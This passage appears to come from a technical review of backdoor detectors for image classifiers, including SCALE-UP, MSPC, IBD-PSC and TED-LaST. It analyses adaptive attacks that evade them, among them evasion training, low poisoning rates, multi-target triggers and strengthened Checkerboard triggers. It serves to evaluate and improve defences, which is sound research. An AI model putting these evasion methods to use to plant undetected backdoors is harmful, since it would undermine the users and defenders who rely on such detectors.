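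A direct check would test whether amplification still separates poisoned images from benign ones with the same original confidence. The main results for SCALE-UP, MSPC and IBD-PSC include neither this comparison nor the original confidence as a baseline. The best available evidence is indirect. IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% of benign target-class images with BadNets. In the network that Wang and colleagues measured, applying the same threshold to the original confidence would have flagged at least 20% of benign target-class images. These were different networks, but the gap is large.

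### Dropout and the fall in confidence

One detector takes the original confidence into account by subtracting from it. In *PSBD*, Li and colleagues run the network $k$ times with dropout and measure how far confidence in the original label falls:

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x)=P_c(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c^{(i)}(x;p).$$

Here $P_c(x)$ is the original confidence in the predicted class $c$, $P_c^{(i)}$ is the confidence in the $i$-th run, and $p$ is the share of neurons that dropout sets to zero. A small fall in confidence suggests a poisoned image. The best value of $p$ depends on the attack, which the defender does not know, so the method sets it adaptively.

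PSBD subtracts the confidence after the disturbance from the confidence before it, so it treats uncertain images differently from IBD-PSC. If a poisoned image's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and an ambiguous benign image's falls from 0.40 to 0.38, PSBD rates the benign image as more suspicious because its fall is smaller. IBD-PSC averages the confidences that remain after the disturbance, so it would flag only the poisoned image.

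Li and colleagues also observe that when dropout changes a benign image's label, the new label tends to be one particular class. Much the same happened to benign images of the target class when Hou and colleagues amplified parameters. Two different disturbances therefore seem to shift benign images towards a few classes, and neither group has established why.

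## Attacks designed against the detector by its own authors

The attackers in the earlier experiments planted their backdoors without trying to evade an amplification test. A real attacker can read the papers and run the published code, so SCALE-UP, MSPC and IBD-PSC also test attacks designed to evade their own detectors. The attack on SCALE-UP reduced detection to chance. The attacks on MSPC and IBD-PSC mostly failed, but the attacker prepared for the wrong mask in MSPC and the wrong layers in IBD-PSC, and neither attack was revised and tried again.

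### What a fair test requires

Kalita and Singh note that detectors often seem to work against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker knows how they work. They conclude that showing a detector is effective requires testing it against an adaptive attack as well as a standard one.

The attacker needs to know the detector's settings as well as its general idea. These settings include SCALE-UP's multipliers and IBD-PSC's rule for choosing layers. Some components are hard to attack even when they are public. For example, a count of matching labels changes in jumps, so the attacker has no gradient to follow and has to replace the count with a smooth approximation. If researchers skip that step, their attack may fail only because it lacks a gradient, which would make the detector look stronger than it is.

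The attacker should also have every power that the threat model allows. Users of SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC rent or download a network that someone else trained, so the attacker may have trained it in any way. Users of MSPC train a network themselves on images they receive, so the attacker controls only the images.

If the defender responds to an attack, for instance by adding a check, the attacker should be allowed to adapt to that response too. Otherwise the test favours the defender, who moved last. The results should also show how evasion affects the network's accuracy and how often the attack changes a prediction, since an attack that ruins accuracy or rarely works is little threat. When Kalita and Singh tested their own stability score, an attacker who penalised unstable predictions could evade it, but the attack succeeded much less often.

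One successful attack proves that attackers can evade a detector, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that they can't, and its value depends on how hard the attacker tried.

### Teaching a network to ignore bright triggers

Guo and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of SCALE-UP and control of the training. SCALE-UP flags images that keep their label when amplified, so the attacker trained the network to assign the target class to a poisoned image but the true label to its amplified copies. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell from 0.971 against the ordinary attack to 0.467 against this one, so poisoned images kept their label under amplification slightly less often than benign ones on average.

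This kind of evasion is probably easy because an amplified image looks very different from the original. The network can learn to distinguish an amplified trigger from an ordinary one, much as it learns to separate two classes, without weakening its response to the unamplified image the attacker will submit.

The experiment covers one attack on one dataset, and the paper doesn't specify which multipliers the attacker used in training. The attack's success still shows that the detector can be evaded, but it's unclear how widely the attack applies, for instance whether an attacker could do the same with WaNet or ISSBA.

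### The reply that noise stops the attack

Guo and colleagues argue that their adaptive attack is fragile. When they added random Gaussian noise to the poisoned images, the attack's success rate dropped sharply, while that of the ordinary BadNets attack barely fell. They suspect that the extra training goal keeps the network from generalising to altered versions of the trigger, and they write that defenders can "easily adopt random noises" against the attack.

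Adding noise is a second defence, and SCALE-UP still cannot tell the poisoned images from the benign ones. The noise only makes the trigger less likely to work, so the defender would have to add it to every image without knowing whether there is an attack.

The defender could instead use noise as a detector and flag images whose label changes when noise is added. But the defender would then have two rules, one for images that are too stable under amplification and one for images that are too unstable under noise. Each rule produces its own false alarms, and the paper doesn't measure the two rules combined.

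The amount of noise also matters. Guo and colleagues call magnitudes below 0.3 small, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A magnitude of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If 0.3 is the standard deviation of the noise, about a third of the pixel values change by more than that before clipping. Their main tests used noise of only 0.05, which they report had no significant effect on accuracy. They don't report accuracy on benign images for the stronger noise.

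The largest gap in the reply is that it does not let the attacker prepare for noise. An attacker who controls the training can include noisy poisoned images labeled with the target class. PhysicalBA already trains on transformed copies in a similar way, and on Tiny ImageNet, Guo and colleagues found that only PhysicalBA and BadNets, of six attacks, withstood noise. A network might struggle to keep the trigger working under noise while ignoring it under amplification, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, it is reasonable to assume that SCALE-UP fails against an attacker who trains the network and knows about the test.

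### Protecting benign images from amplified parameters

IBD-PSC amplifies a classifier's batch normalisation parameters, which should lower its confidence on benign images but not on poisoned ones. Hou and colleagues designed an attack that trains the network to keep classifying benign images correctly when these parameters are amplified, so that benign images look as stable as poisoned ones.

One reviewer objected that an attacker would normally control only the poisoned images. The researchers reply in *To AC* that they assume the user downloads a network from a stranger, who can change every training image and the training objective. That is the right standard for this threat model, and it makes the attacker much stronger than one who can only add images to a dataset.

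The attacker has to balance ordinary backdoor training against the evasion goal. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for the smallest and largest weights the researchers put on ordinary training.

| Attack | Weight on ordinary training | Accuracy on benign images | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 77.5% | 99.2% | 0.992 |
| BadNets | 0.99 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 0.996 |
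| WaNet | 0.2 | 90.6% | 94.8% | 0.947 |
| WaNet | 0.99 | 87.9% | 81.3% | 0.819 |
| BATT | 0.2 | 85.1% | 98.6% | 0.986 |
| BATT | 0.99 | 83.1% | 98.1% | 0.979 |

At the two intermediate weights, 0.5 and 0.9, every AUROC was above 0.93. The attack lowered accuracy by about 4 to 17 percentage points from the 94.4% that a clean network reached. A buyer who expects 94% would probably notice a drop to 77.5% but might accept 90.6%.

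The accuracy losses do not follow a clear pattern. At a weight of 0.99, the evasion goal makes up only 1% of the training objective, yet accuracy is still 5 to 11 points below that of a clean network. WaNet is also hardest to detect at that setting, where evasion has the least weight. Swapping the two weights would make the WaNet results easier to understand, but the BadNets results would then be the opposite of what one would expect. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much a better version of the attack would reduce accuracy.

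### Why the choice of layers saved the detector

Hou and colleagues credit the detector's success to the search that decides how many layers to amplify. The search stopped at 10 layers on an ordinary backdoored network but went on to 15 on the adaptive one. The attacker had protected benign images against amplification of a fixed set of layers, so the search continued until it reached layers the attack had not covered.

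An attacker who knew the rule could have predicted this, because the search needs only benign images and published settings. The attacker can run it on the network before releasing it and see where it stops. The obvious next step is to protect benign images at that depth too and repeat the search. Training cannot directly optimise the search's sudden stop, and the attack avoids this difficulty by fixing the layers in advance, but a fair test would have included the search in the attack.

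The detector also has little room left. A ResNet-18 has 20 batch normalisation layers, and IBD-PSC builds five networks with $k$ to $k+4$ of them amplified. This requires

$$k+4\le 20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le 16.$$

The adaptive network had already raised $k$ to 15 layers. If the attacker could raise it by two more, the detector could no longer build all five networks.

Even before that point, a search that stops later could weaken detection of some attacks. In the earlier comparison of layer choices, amplifying all the layers at once made detection much worse for Blend and the label-consistent attack. Neither appears in the adaptive test, which uses BadNets, WaNet and BATT. Training a network to resist amplification at so many depths might destroy its accuracy or its backdoor. A defender could judge how far to trust the layer search by testing this.

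### Making poisoned images less certain

Hou and colleagues added a second, more direct attack that reviewers had suggested. It leaves the benign images alone and lowers the network's confidence in the poisoned ones. When training on poisoned images, the attacker aims for an amplified copy of the network to have a confidence of 0.8 in the target class instead of 1.

The target of 0.8 makes sense because IBD-PSC flags an image when its average confidence exceeds 0.9. If the training worked perfectly and carried over to the copies the defender builds, every poisoned image would score 0.8 and pass. The AUROC would hardly change, though, because most benign images score far below 0.8 after amplification. F1 is the better measure of this attack because it depends on the threshold.

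| Attack | Setting | Accuracy on benign images | Attack success rate | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.01 | 83.2% | 88.7% | 0.877 | 0.924 |
| BadNets | 0.1 | 80.2% | 87.4% | 0.874 | 0.861 |
| BadNets | 0.5 | 10.1% | 99.7% | – | – |
| WaNet | 0.01 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| WaNet | 0.1 | 87.1% | 99.2% | 0.985 | 0.934 |
| WaNet | 0.5 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 0.887 | 0.895 |
| BATT | 0.01 | 74.5% | 99.7% | 0.996 | 0.982 |
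| BATT | 0.1 | 64.8% | 99.8% | – | – |
| BATT | 0.5 | 46.3% | 99.4% | – | – |

The setting appears to be the weight on the evasion goal, because accuracy falls as the setting rises. The printed formula suggests the reverse, but it probably contains an error, since it also mixes two symbols for the weight. The researchers counted the attack as a failure when accuracy fell below 70% and did not measure detection in those cases.

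The lowest F1 in the table is 0.861. F1 combines the true positive rate $t$ with precision, and precision cannot exceed 1, so

$$t\ \ge\ \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}=\frac{0.861}{1.139}\approx 0.76.$$

IBD-PSC caught at least three quarters of the poisoned images wherever the researchers measured detection, because the attack left most of them above the threshold.

It also made the backdoor easier to notice. At a setting of 0.5, the BadNets network classified only 10.1% of benign images correctly, about what it would score by putting every CIFAR-10 image in the same class. Hou and colleagues found that 99.6% of the benign images it misclassified ended up in the target class, compared with 15% for an ordinary BadNets network. For BATT, the share rose from 11% to 95%. A buyer could see this pattern by sorting the network's mistakes by class. The researchers think the softer training goal makes the network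 associate ordinary features of the poisoned pictures, as well as the trigger, with the target class.

WaNet kept its accuracy best. *To AC* suggests that this is because it distorts the whole picture, leaving few ordinary features for the network to associate with the target class. But at the setting that kept 90.9% accuracy, the detector separated WaNet images from clean ones almost perfectly.

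Hou and colleagues also tried two harsher versions. In one, the attacker trains the amplified network to give poisoned images their true labels, the same aim that defeated SCALE-UP. This failed to create a working backdoor and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. In the other, the attacker trains the amplified network to put poisoned images in some third class, which lowered accuracy by more than 30 points.

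The researchers say the first failure fits their theorem, which predicts that amplification pushes every image into the target class. But the failure may simply reflect a harder training problem. SCALE-UP gives the network two different pictures, so the network can learn to classify them differently. IBD-PSC gives the same picture to two networks whose parameters differ only by a fixed scaling, and training those networks to produce opposite outputs is much harder. This is an advantage of amplifying parameters, although a failed training run does not prove that no attacker could succeed.

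### A warning about the AUROC figures

In both designs, the AUROC nearly equals the attack success rate. In 17 of the 18 pairs that Hou and colleagues report, the two differ by 0.01 or less. They measure different things, and there is no general reason for them to be this close.

The two tables would agree if the researchers counted every triggered image as poisoned, including those that failed to fool the network, and if those failures scored below nearly every benign image. The failures could score that low if amplification makes the network respond to a trigger it had missed before. The network would then assign the image to the target class, and its confidence in the original label would fall. In that case, WaNet's low score of 0.819 would come mainly from the 19% of triggered images on which the attack failed, and the detector would have caught nearly all the others. The tables might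 also disagree because of a copying error. Under either explanation, 0.819 is weak evidence that the attacker came close to evading the detector.

### A trigger fitted to a known mask

The attacker in MSPC has less power because the defender trains the network. Pal and colleagues give this attacker a backdoored network and the mask that MSPC learned for it. The attacker then looks for a new trigger that makes the network change its prediction for a poisoned image when the defender masks and amplifies the image.

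The attack worked completely on that network. The score runs from −1, when no amplified copy keeps its label, to 1, when all of them do.

| Images | Average MSPC score | Share of copies that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, original trigger | 0.991 | 99.6% |
| Poisoned, new trigger | −0.725 | 13.8% |
| Benign | −0.684 | 15.8% |

With the new trigger, the poisoned images were slightly less stable than the benign ones, and the attack still succeeded every time. Pal and colleagues then put the new trigger into 10% of a training set, trained a new network and ran MSPC from the start. The AUROC was 0.955, about the same as the 0.951 for ordinary BadNets.

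They offer two explanations. Several different masks may work equally well, so the defender may learn one that the attacker did not prepare for. The trigger's effect may also depend on the network the attacker computed it for. Either would help the defender in practice, since MSPC always learns its mask after the attacker has handed over the images.

The attacker here prepared for one network and one mask, and Pal and colleagues describe this as "possibly" the strongest adversary. A stronger attacker would expect the retraining. It could train several of its own networks on the new trigger, learn a mask for each, and look for a trigger that evades them all. The threat model permits this attack because it requires no access to the defender's network. The published test stops after the first round, so it shows that a trigger made for one network does not carry over to the next, but it does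 not cover this stronger attacker.

The result also comes with an impossible standard deviation. The paper gives a mean AUROC of 0.9546 over three runs and a standard deviation of 0.3333. Three values with that mean add up to 2.8638, and none can exceed 1. They are furthest apart when two of them equal 1 and the third is 0.8638, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.0454)^2+(0.0908)^2}{2}}\approx 0.079.$$

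Some software divides by three instead of two, which gives 0.064. The printed value is more than four times the maximum, so the researchers may have meant 0.0333 or 0.0033.

The mean is more likely to be right than the standard deviation, because the standard deviation for ordinary BadNets was only 0.004. In that case the mistake is harmless, since no run can have scored below 0.86. If the standard deviation is right instead, the mean can be at most 0.81 and at least one run scored badly.

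### Poisoning fewer images

An attacker can also try to avoid detection by poisoning fewer training images, so that the network learns a weaker link between the trigger and the target class. Guo et al. and Hou et al. both present this as an adaptive attack. It requires no knowledge of the detector, and its results are easy to misread because a lower poisoning rate also makes more of the attacks fail.

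A triggered image that fails to fool the network gets its correct label, so letting it through does no harm. The detector's results therefore depend on whether researchers count all triggered images or only those that fool the network.

In the BadNets test that Guo and colleagues ran at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, less than 70% of the triggered images succeeded, and SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 for those and above 0.8 for all of them. Taking these limits as exact values, the AUROC $a$ for the failed images follows from

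$$0.7\times 0.95+0.3\times a=0.8,\qquad a=0.45.$$

The detector would then barely distinguish the failed images from benign ones, which is correct if the network does not respond to the trigger, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.8 is not a weakness of the detector.

The next table gives Hou and colleagues' results for IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10. Before measuring detection for WaNet at 0.5% and 1%, they removed the triggered images that failed to fool the network.

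| Poisoning rate | BadNets, success / AUROC | WaNet, success / AUROC | BATT, success / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% / 0.955 | 3.9% / 0.936 | 96.1% / 0.913 |
| 1% | 100% / 0.950 | 28.6% / 0.953 | 99.3% / 0.948 |
| 2% | 100% / 0.999 | 96.8% / 0.966 | 99.9% / 0.999 |
| 10% | 100% / 1.000 | 99.7% / 0.984 | 100% / 0.999 |

When the poisoning rate falls below 2%, detection gets worse for all three attacks. The lower rate doesn't weaken the BadNets backdoor, which still works every time, and it weakens BATT very little. The detector remains useful, but the attacker does better this way than with several of the tailored attacks. The BadNets attack in this test is much stronger than the one Guo and colleagues ran at 0.4%, so the lowest usable poisoning rate evidently depends on the trigger and the training.

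On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers tested poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. IBD-PSC's AUROC stayed above 0.99 for BadNets and BATT at every rate. At 2%, WaNet fooled the network on only 0.4% of images. At 4%, it fooled the network on 18% of images, and IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.944.

The detectors also differ widely on WaNet at low poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5% and 1%, SCALE-UP scored 0.461 and 0.467 and STRIP did worse still, even though the researchers counted only successful attacks. TeCo, which compares an image's resistance to different corruptions, caught every successful WaNet image at both rates, but wrongly flagged 15.6% of benign images at 0.5% and 6.8% at 1%. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that TeCo did slightly better than their own method, but point out that it takes much longer to run.

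As mentioned earlier, the true and false positive rates printed for their own WaNet result at 0.5% (0.791 and 0.864) rule out the printed AUROC of 0.936. The same three numbers appear in the copy that Hou and colleagues posted on OpenReview and in *To AC*, so the error goes back at least to the replies to reviewers.

Moving the decimal point to make the false positive rate 8.64% would fit the AUROC but not the F1 of 0.927 reported for the same test. With a true positive rate of 0.791, F1 can't exceed 0.883, even with no false positives. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.927 for BATT at this poisoning rate, so someone may have copied it into the wrong column.

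The practical stakes in this case are small because the trigger fooled the network on only 3.9% of triggered images. If the true positive rate is correct, the detector missed about a fifth of those successful cases, so roughly 8 in every 1,000 triggered images got through with the attacker's label.

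## Later attacks that remove the signal

In Hou and colleagues' adaptive tests, the attacker controlled all of training, knew how IBD-PSC worked and still mostly failed. An attack called Checkerboard evades the same detector, although its attacker alters only 20 training images, has no influence over how the victim trains the network, and does not design the trigger around IBD-PSC. This is possible because amplification tests rely on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. If the trigger influences the network less strongly, the test has little to detect, whether or not the attacker meant to evade it.

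### Poisoned images that lose confidence like benign ones

*Checkerboard* runs IBD-PSC on ResNet-18 networks trained on two datasets. The poisoned training images all keep their correct labels.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training images | 20 (0.04%) | 520 (0.4%) |
| Attack success rate | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| IBD-PSC, true positive rate | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| IBD-PSC, false positive rate | 5.15% | 1.98% |

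On both datasets, IBD-PSC flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the benign ones. On CIFAR-10, flagging 5.15% of images at random would catch almost twice as many poisoned images as IBD-PSC did.

Triggers that failed to fool the network cannot explain the low detection rate. Even if every flagged image in the ImageNet subset was a successful attack, the detector caught only $1.5/0.838\approx 1.8\%$ of the successful attacks. Misconfiguration is also an unlikely cause. The researchers gave the detector clean images equal to 0.2% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 100 images, the same number that Hou and colleagues used. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is also within the 1.7% to 14.3% range that they found on backdoored networks.

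A lower threshold would not help much either. The researchers tracked confidence on CIFAR-10 through the five amplified networks and found that it behaved similarly for poisoned and benign images. IBD-PSC assumes that confidence stays high for poisoned images, but here it does not.

*Checkerboard* also tests MM-BD, and the result suggests a reason. MM-BD looks for a class that the network can favour over all others by an unusually large margin, as a backdoor often produces such a margin for its target class. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a maximum margin of 5.03, within the range of 4.73 to 5.96 across all classes. Because the labels were correct, the trigger had to compete with real features of the target class during training, and the network may have learned it as one clue among several.

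Correct labels alone do not hide a backdoor from IBD-PSC, which did well in tests by Hou and colleagues against two other attacks that keep correct labels, the label-consistent attack and NARCISSUS. The small number of poisoned images may matter more. The lowest poisoning rate Hou's group tried on CIFAR-10 was 0.5%, or 250 images. *Checkerboard* includes a version with 500 poisoned images and a stronger trigger, but reports only its success rate, which is 100%. Running IBD-PSC on that version would help separate the effect of using few poisoned images from that of the trigger.

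The paper's 19 defences do not include SCALE-UP or MSPC, and it is hard to predict how SCALE-UP would do. The trigger makes each CIFAR-10 pixel lighter or darker by 10/255 (about 0.04). At a multiplier of 5, every pixel originally above about 0.24 becomes white whichever way the trigger changed it, so the pattern survives only in the dark parts of the image. Blend loses its faint overlay in much the same way, and SCALE-UP did badly against Blend. But in the dark parts the pattern becomes five times as strong, which might be enough for the classifier to keep predicting the same label.

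Most detectors that examine features or training behaviour also failed. FLARE, a later detector by Hou and others, found none of the poisoned images on either dataset. FREAK, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in an input, did better than the rest. It caught 49% of poisoned CIFAR-10 images but also flagged 14% of benign ones.

### One trigger with several target classes

A second way to weaken the signal is to make the target class depend on what the picture shows, as in the attacks from *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. In the version with ten targets, the trigger makes the model assign each CIFAR-10 image to the next class on the list after its true one, so a frog image with the trigger is labeled "horse".

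The test assumes that the trigger alone determines the label, so it can fail when the label also depends on the image's class. If the amplified network mistakes a frog for a deer, the trigger produces "dog" instead of the label it produced before amplification. Confidence in that earlier label falls, and the image looks benign. This would explain why poisoned images kept their labels under parameter amplification only when there was a single target class.

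The researchers' main experiment evaluates detectors less directly, so that they can be compared with methods that repair a network. The researchers used each detector to select the most suspicious 1% of the training images, made the network unlearn those images, and measured how often the attack still worked.

The next table gives the results for IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. With one target class, the attack success rate was at most about 12% after every defence in the comparison.

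| Target classes | Attack success rate after IBD-PSC and unlearning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 8.6 |
| 5 | 43.0% | 35.6 |
| 8 | 51.6% | 34.0 |
| 10 | 72.5% | 9.1 |

The defence still works with two targets but gets worse as the number of targets grows. The frog example suggests why. If amplification made the network confuse classes at random, a triggered image would keep its label half the time with two equal groups of source classes, but only a tenth of the time with ten groups. The standard deviations for five and eight targets are so large that the defence probably succeeded in some of the five runs and failed in others.

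The clearest comparison for SCALE-UP is at lower poisoning rates, with five target classes that the researchers chose to make the attack easier to learn.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | SCALE-UP and unlearning | IBD-PSC and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 83.1% | 80.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.6% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 41.1% |

SCALE-UP made almost no difference, but it may still have detected many poisoned images. The network had to unlearn 1% of the training set, or 500 images, and at a poisoning rate of 0.4% only 200 images were poisoned. At least 300 of the 500 were therefore benign, however well the detector ranked them. A good detector could also score badly if the unlearning failed.

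At a 5% rate there are 2,500 poisoned images, which removes the first problem, but IBD-PSC still did badly with ten targets. This result and the direct measurements under amplification are fairly strong evidence against IBD-PSC. The evidence against SCALE-UP is weaker. The researchers think both tests rely on the network overfitting the trigger, so they did not repeat the amplification experiment with pixels.

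This evasion lowers the attack's success rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, an ordinary single-target attack succeeded 87.8% of the time. With a simple assignment of targets, the success rate fell to 50.7% for five target classes and 43.8% for ten. A better assignment raised the five-class rate to 73.0%. The attacker also can't make the classifier put every picture in the same class, which matters if only one wrong class is useful.

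### Why SCALE-UP did well with ten infected classes

Guo and colleagues had already tested SCALE-UP on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor for each of its ten classes, and the AUROC was at least 0.883. The number of triggers may explain why this result is better than the poor one above. If each backdoor has its own trigger, each can work like an ordinary single-target attack, in which the network needs to recognise only the trigger, not the object in the picture.

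*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* supports this explanation with tests of another attack, One-to-N, which uses a separate trigger for each target class. After IBD-PSC and unlearning, One-to-N's success rate was below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. With a shared trigger, the rate was below 40% only with two targets.

The comparison is inconclusive for SCALE-UP because it uses IBD-PSC, and its One-to-N triggers are patches that differ in intensity. Pixel amplification could turn a dark grey patch into the lighter patch for another target class, which would change the label even though each class has its own trigger. SCALE-UP might therefore work well against ten triggers of different shapes but poorly against ten shades of the same one.

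The two results also use different measures. Guo and colleagues scored how well SCALE-UP separated poisoned from benign images, whereas the later test measured how much of the attack survived unlearning. Both results could be correct even if SCALE-UP ranked the images equally well in each case. An AUROC for SCALE-UP on the shared-trigger attack would show whether the results really conflict.

### Triggered images between the classes

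Feng and colleagues' attack, Eminence, is designed to violate the assumption that a poisoned image lies well inside the target class. It places triggered images in a sparsely populated region near the boundaries between classes, where a small change can alter the prediction. By default, it poisons 0.01% of the training images, or five images on CIFAR-10.

Feng's group reports that IBD-PSC typically caught under 10% of the poisoned images, with an F1 often near zero. SCALE-UP had a higher true positive rate and F1, the reverse of the usual ranking. The group attributes this to SCALE-UP's "aggressive design and assumptions" and writes that its detection power drops at much lower poisoning rates. It gives no figures for such a drop, and 0.01% is already the lowest poisoning rate in the attacks it compares.

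Their caution may still be justified, because flagging too many images can also raise the true positive rate and F1. With equal numbers of poisoned and benign images, a screen that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The description of the test omits SCALE-UP's false positive rate and the thresholds, so it is unclear whether SCALE-UP detected the trigger.

People who design attacks can choose their test settings as freely as people who design detectors, and have the same reason to choose favorable ones. For example, *Checkerboard* gives every attack 20 poisoned images in its main CIFAR-10 comparison, and a rival called SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern, succeeds 0.4% of the time. With 500 images and its own published settings, SIG succeeds 92.5% of the time.

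Of these outside tests of IBD-PSC, the one in *Checkerboard* is closest to the detector's original use, and it includes both error rates. However, the attack's designers ran this test. The result would be more convincing if a group with no stake in either method repeated it, especially with different numbers of poisoned images.

### Related detectors under combined attacks

Attackers can also combine several methods of weakening the signal. Mo and colleagues tested such combinations against STRIP and TeCo but not SCALE-UP or IBD-PSC, so their results are only indirect evidence about amplification. STRIP is more similar to amplification tests than TeCo is, because it also checks for stable predictions.

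The attacks use three techniques: correct labels and incomplete triggers, as in Adaptive-Patch, and several target classes for one trigger. Mo's group trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each detector on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 benign images. The table gives the F1 scores, including those for the group's own detector, TED-LaST.

| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
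| Plain square patch | 0.973 | 0.291 | 0.980 |
| Patch, with some correct labels | 0.079 | 0.479 | 0.903 |
| Patch, two target classes | 0.087 | 0.019 | 0.955 |
| Patch, correct labels and two target classes | 0.946 | 0.019 | 0.946 |
| Overlay, only partly shown in training | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.995 |
| Overlay, all three tricks | 0.131 | 0.019 | 0.910 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.082 | 0.646 | 0.937 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.929 |

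An F1 of 0.019 is worse than guessing. In several of these cases the precision was 16.7%, which fits a detector that caught about 10 of the 1,000 poisoned images and flagged about 50 benign ones:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 10}{2\times 10+50+990}\approx 0.019.$$

STRIP's failures are fairly convincing because it did so well on the plain patch. But it is hard to explain why its F1 recovers to 0.946 when an attack combines correct labels with multiple targets, since each trick makes STRIP fail on its own. The tables give no standard deviations, so chance differences between networks could account for much of this.

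The TeCo results are less informative because TeCo already did badly on the plain patch. Its precision and F1 on that patch imply that it caught about 18% of poisoned images and flagged about 6% of benign ones. A detector with those rates can't have an AUROC above roughly 0.95, but Hou and colleagues measured 0.998 for TeCo against BadNets. TeCo's low scores on harder attacks may reflect the network or how Mo's group ran TeCo as much as the attackers' evasion methods.

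In the original tests, IBD-PSC almost perfectly detected Adaptive-Patch, which uses correct labels and incomplete triggers, so these techniques seem less dangerous to it than the use of several target classes. SCALE-UP also did well on Adaptive-Patch, but it did badly on TaCT, which uses correct labels too.

### Replies from defenders

TED-LaST was developed in response to attacks of this kind. It follows an image through the layers of the network instead of testing whether the prediction is stable. At each layer, it ranks a set of reference images by how close they are to the new image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. If the new image is a benign lorry, a reference lorry should be among the nearest at every layer. If it is a frog with a trigger that the network classifies as a lorry, it may be close to frogs in the early layers and to lorries only in later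 ones.

Mo and colleagues measure this movement by adding up the changes in rank $K_l$ from layer to layer:

$$\mathrm{CTD}(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N-1}\lvert K_{l+1}(x)-K_l(x)\rvert.$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers. If the lorry's ranks are 1, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 2, and if the frog's are 40, 25, 6 and 1, it is 39. The finished detector gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, then checks whether the pattern of ranks is unusual for the predicted class. It does not use the total directly.

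TED-LaST's F1 was at least 0.85 against every attack in the main tests, including those on a 100-class ImageNet subset with the much deeper ResNet-101. But it needs access to the network's layers and 200 labelled benign images per class, which on CIFAR-10 is 20 times what IBD-PSC needs. Its threshold is set for a false positive rate of 5%.

TED-LaST's success with several target classes only partly answers the All-to-X attacks, because Mo and colleagues used two target classes, and IBD-PSC still worked with two. The attacks in their tests combine general methods of poisoning data, and none trains a network to lower TED-LaST's score. TED-LaST therefore still has to be tested against an attacker who knows this particular detector.

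A defender facing Checkerboard can skip detection and clean every image before classifying it. *Checkerboard* tests this with light blurring and JPEG compression, which both remove fine detail. The attackers respond with a coarser pattern and 100 poisoned images instead of 20, and can also double the trigger's strength at attack time. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Cleaning step | Original attack | Coarser pattern | Coarser pattern, doubled strength |
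|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, moderate | 0.7% | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.8% | 23.9% | 94.6% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.6% | 47.5% | 98.4% |

Cleaning stops the original attack almost completely and lowers accuracy on benign images by one to three percentage points. It is much less effective against an attacker who expects it. A filter that subtracts the exact checkerboard pattern does worse than blurring even on the original attack. The filter lowers the attack's success rate to 50%, and doubling the trigger's strength brings the rate back up to 89%.

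The adapted attack may be easier to detect because it uses five times as many poisoned images and often a stronger trigger. Both changes could strengthen the network's response to the trigger and restore some of the signal that IBD-PSC measures. The paper tests IBD-PSC only on the original attack, so it doesn't show whether an attacker can defeat cleaning and amplification at the same time.
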